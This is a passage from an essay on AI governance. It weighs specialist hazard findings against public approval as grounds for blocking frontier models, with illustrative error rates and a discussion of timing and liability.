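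Amodei's plan puts more weight on the hazard finding. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on risk assessment, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and control of the overall pace. According to Barkha Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step as well as a commercial release. These rules would have covered the research model involved in the Hugging Face incident. Elected legislators would provide the public mandate by passing the law, and regulators would then decide about each model.

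Abiri (2026) argues in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that a developer can't secure a mandate by being open, because publishing rules doesn't make a company accountable to the people those rules affect. He discusses the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. In 2023, Anthropic had asked roughly 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for such a document, and the result overlapped with the company's own by about half. The model trained on the public's version was less biased on nine measures and performed equally well. Abiri stresses the half that differed. Some of that difference may be in emphasis rather than disagreement, but it suggests that the public would not simply approve what a developer writes.

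In Abiri's other example, the US Department of Defense demanded in February 2026 to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. American forces reportedly kept using Claude during strikes on Iran. Anthropic had set its ethical exclusions by contract, and Abiri concludes that legislatures and the public should decide such questions. A public mandate would have given the exclusions a firmer basis, if the public agreed with them.

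The wording of a combined rule determines whether failing one test is enough to block a product. If a product needs both a satisfactory hazard finding and public approval before release, failing either test can stop it. If regulators may block a product only when specialists find a hazard and the public also wants it blocked, a popular chatbot that helps with pathogens stays on sale. A legislature that wanted a careful rule could easily end up with the second version, since companies would lobby for it and it sounds as balanced as the first.

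Requiring approval from both specialists and the public also stops more safe products. Suppose, with invented figures, that specialists miss 20 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly stop 10 per cent of safe ones, while the public misses 90 per cent of dangerous models and stops 20 per cent of safe ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, the combined gate misses 18 per cent of dangerous models, hardly better than the specialists alone, but stops 28 per cent of safe ones. The case for public approval therefore has to rest on people's right to refuse even a safe technology.

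Timing is the biggest practical difficulty. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about it, while Nesta's panel on Consult, a far simpler product, took longer. Nobody could convene a panel for every training run or internal test, which is where the Hugging Face trouble started. That favours the plan in which a citizens' assembly sets the limits in advance and specialists apply them. Preventing sexual images made without consent doesn't require a panel or an assembly, because a legislature can ban the tools, as the EU has done.

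Some hazards will get past both steps, and then liability becomes important. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly caused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability is not enough alone because the incentives are misaligned. For example, a court could make the seller of an undressing app compensate its victims, but no company could pay for the 10 million deaths in the invented pandemic.
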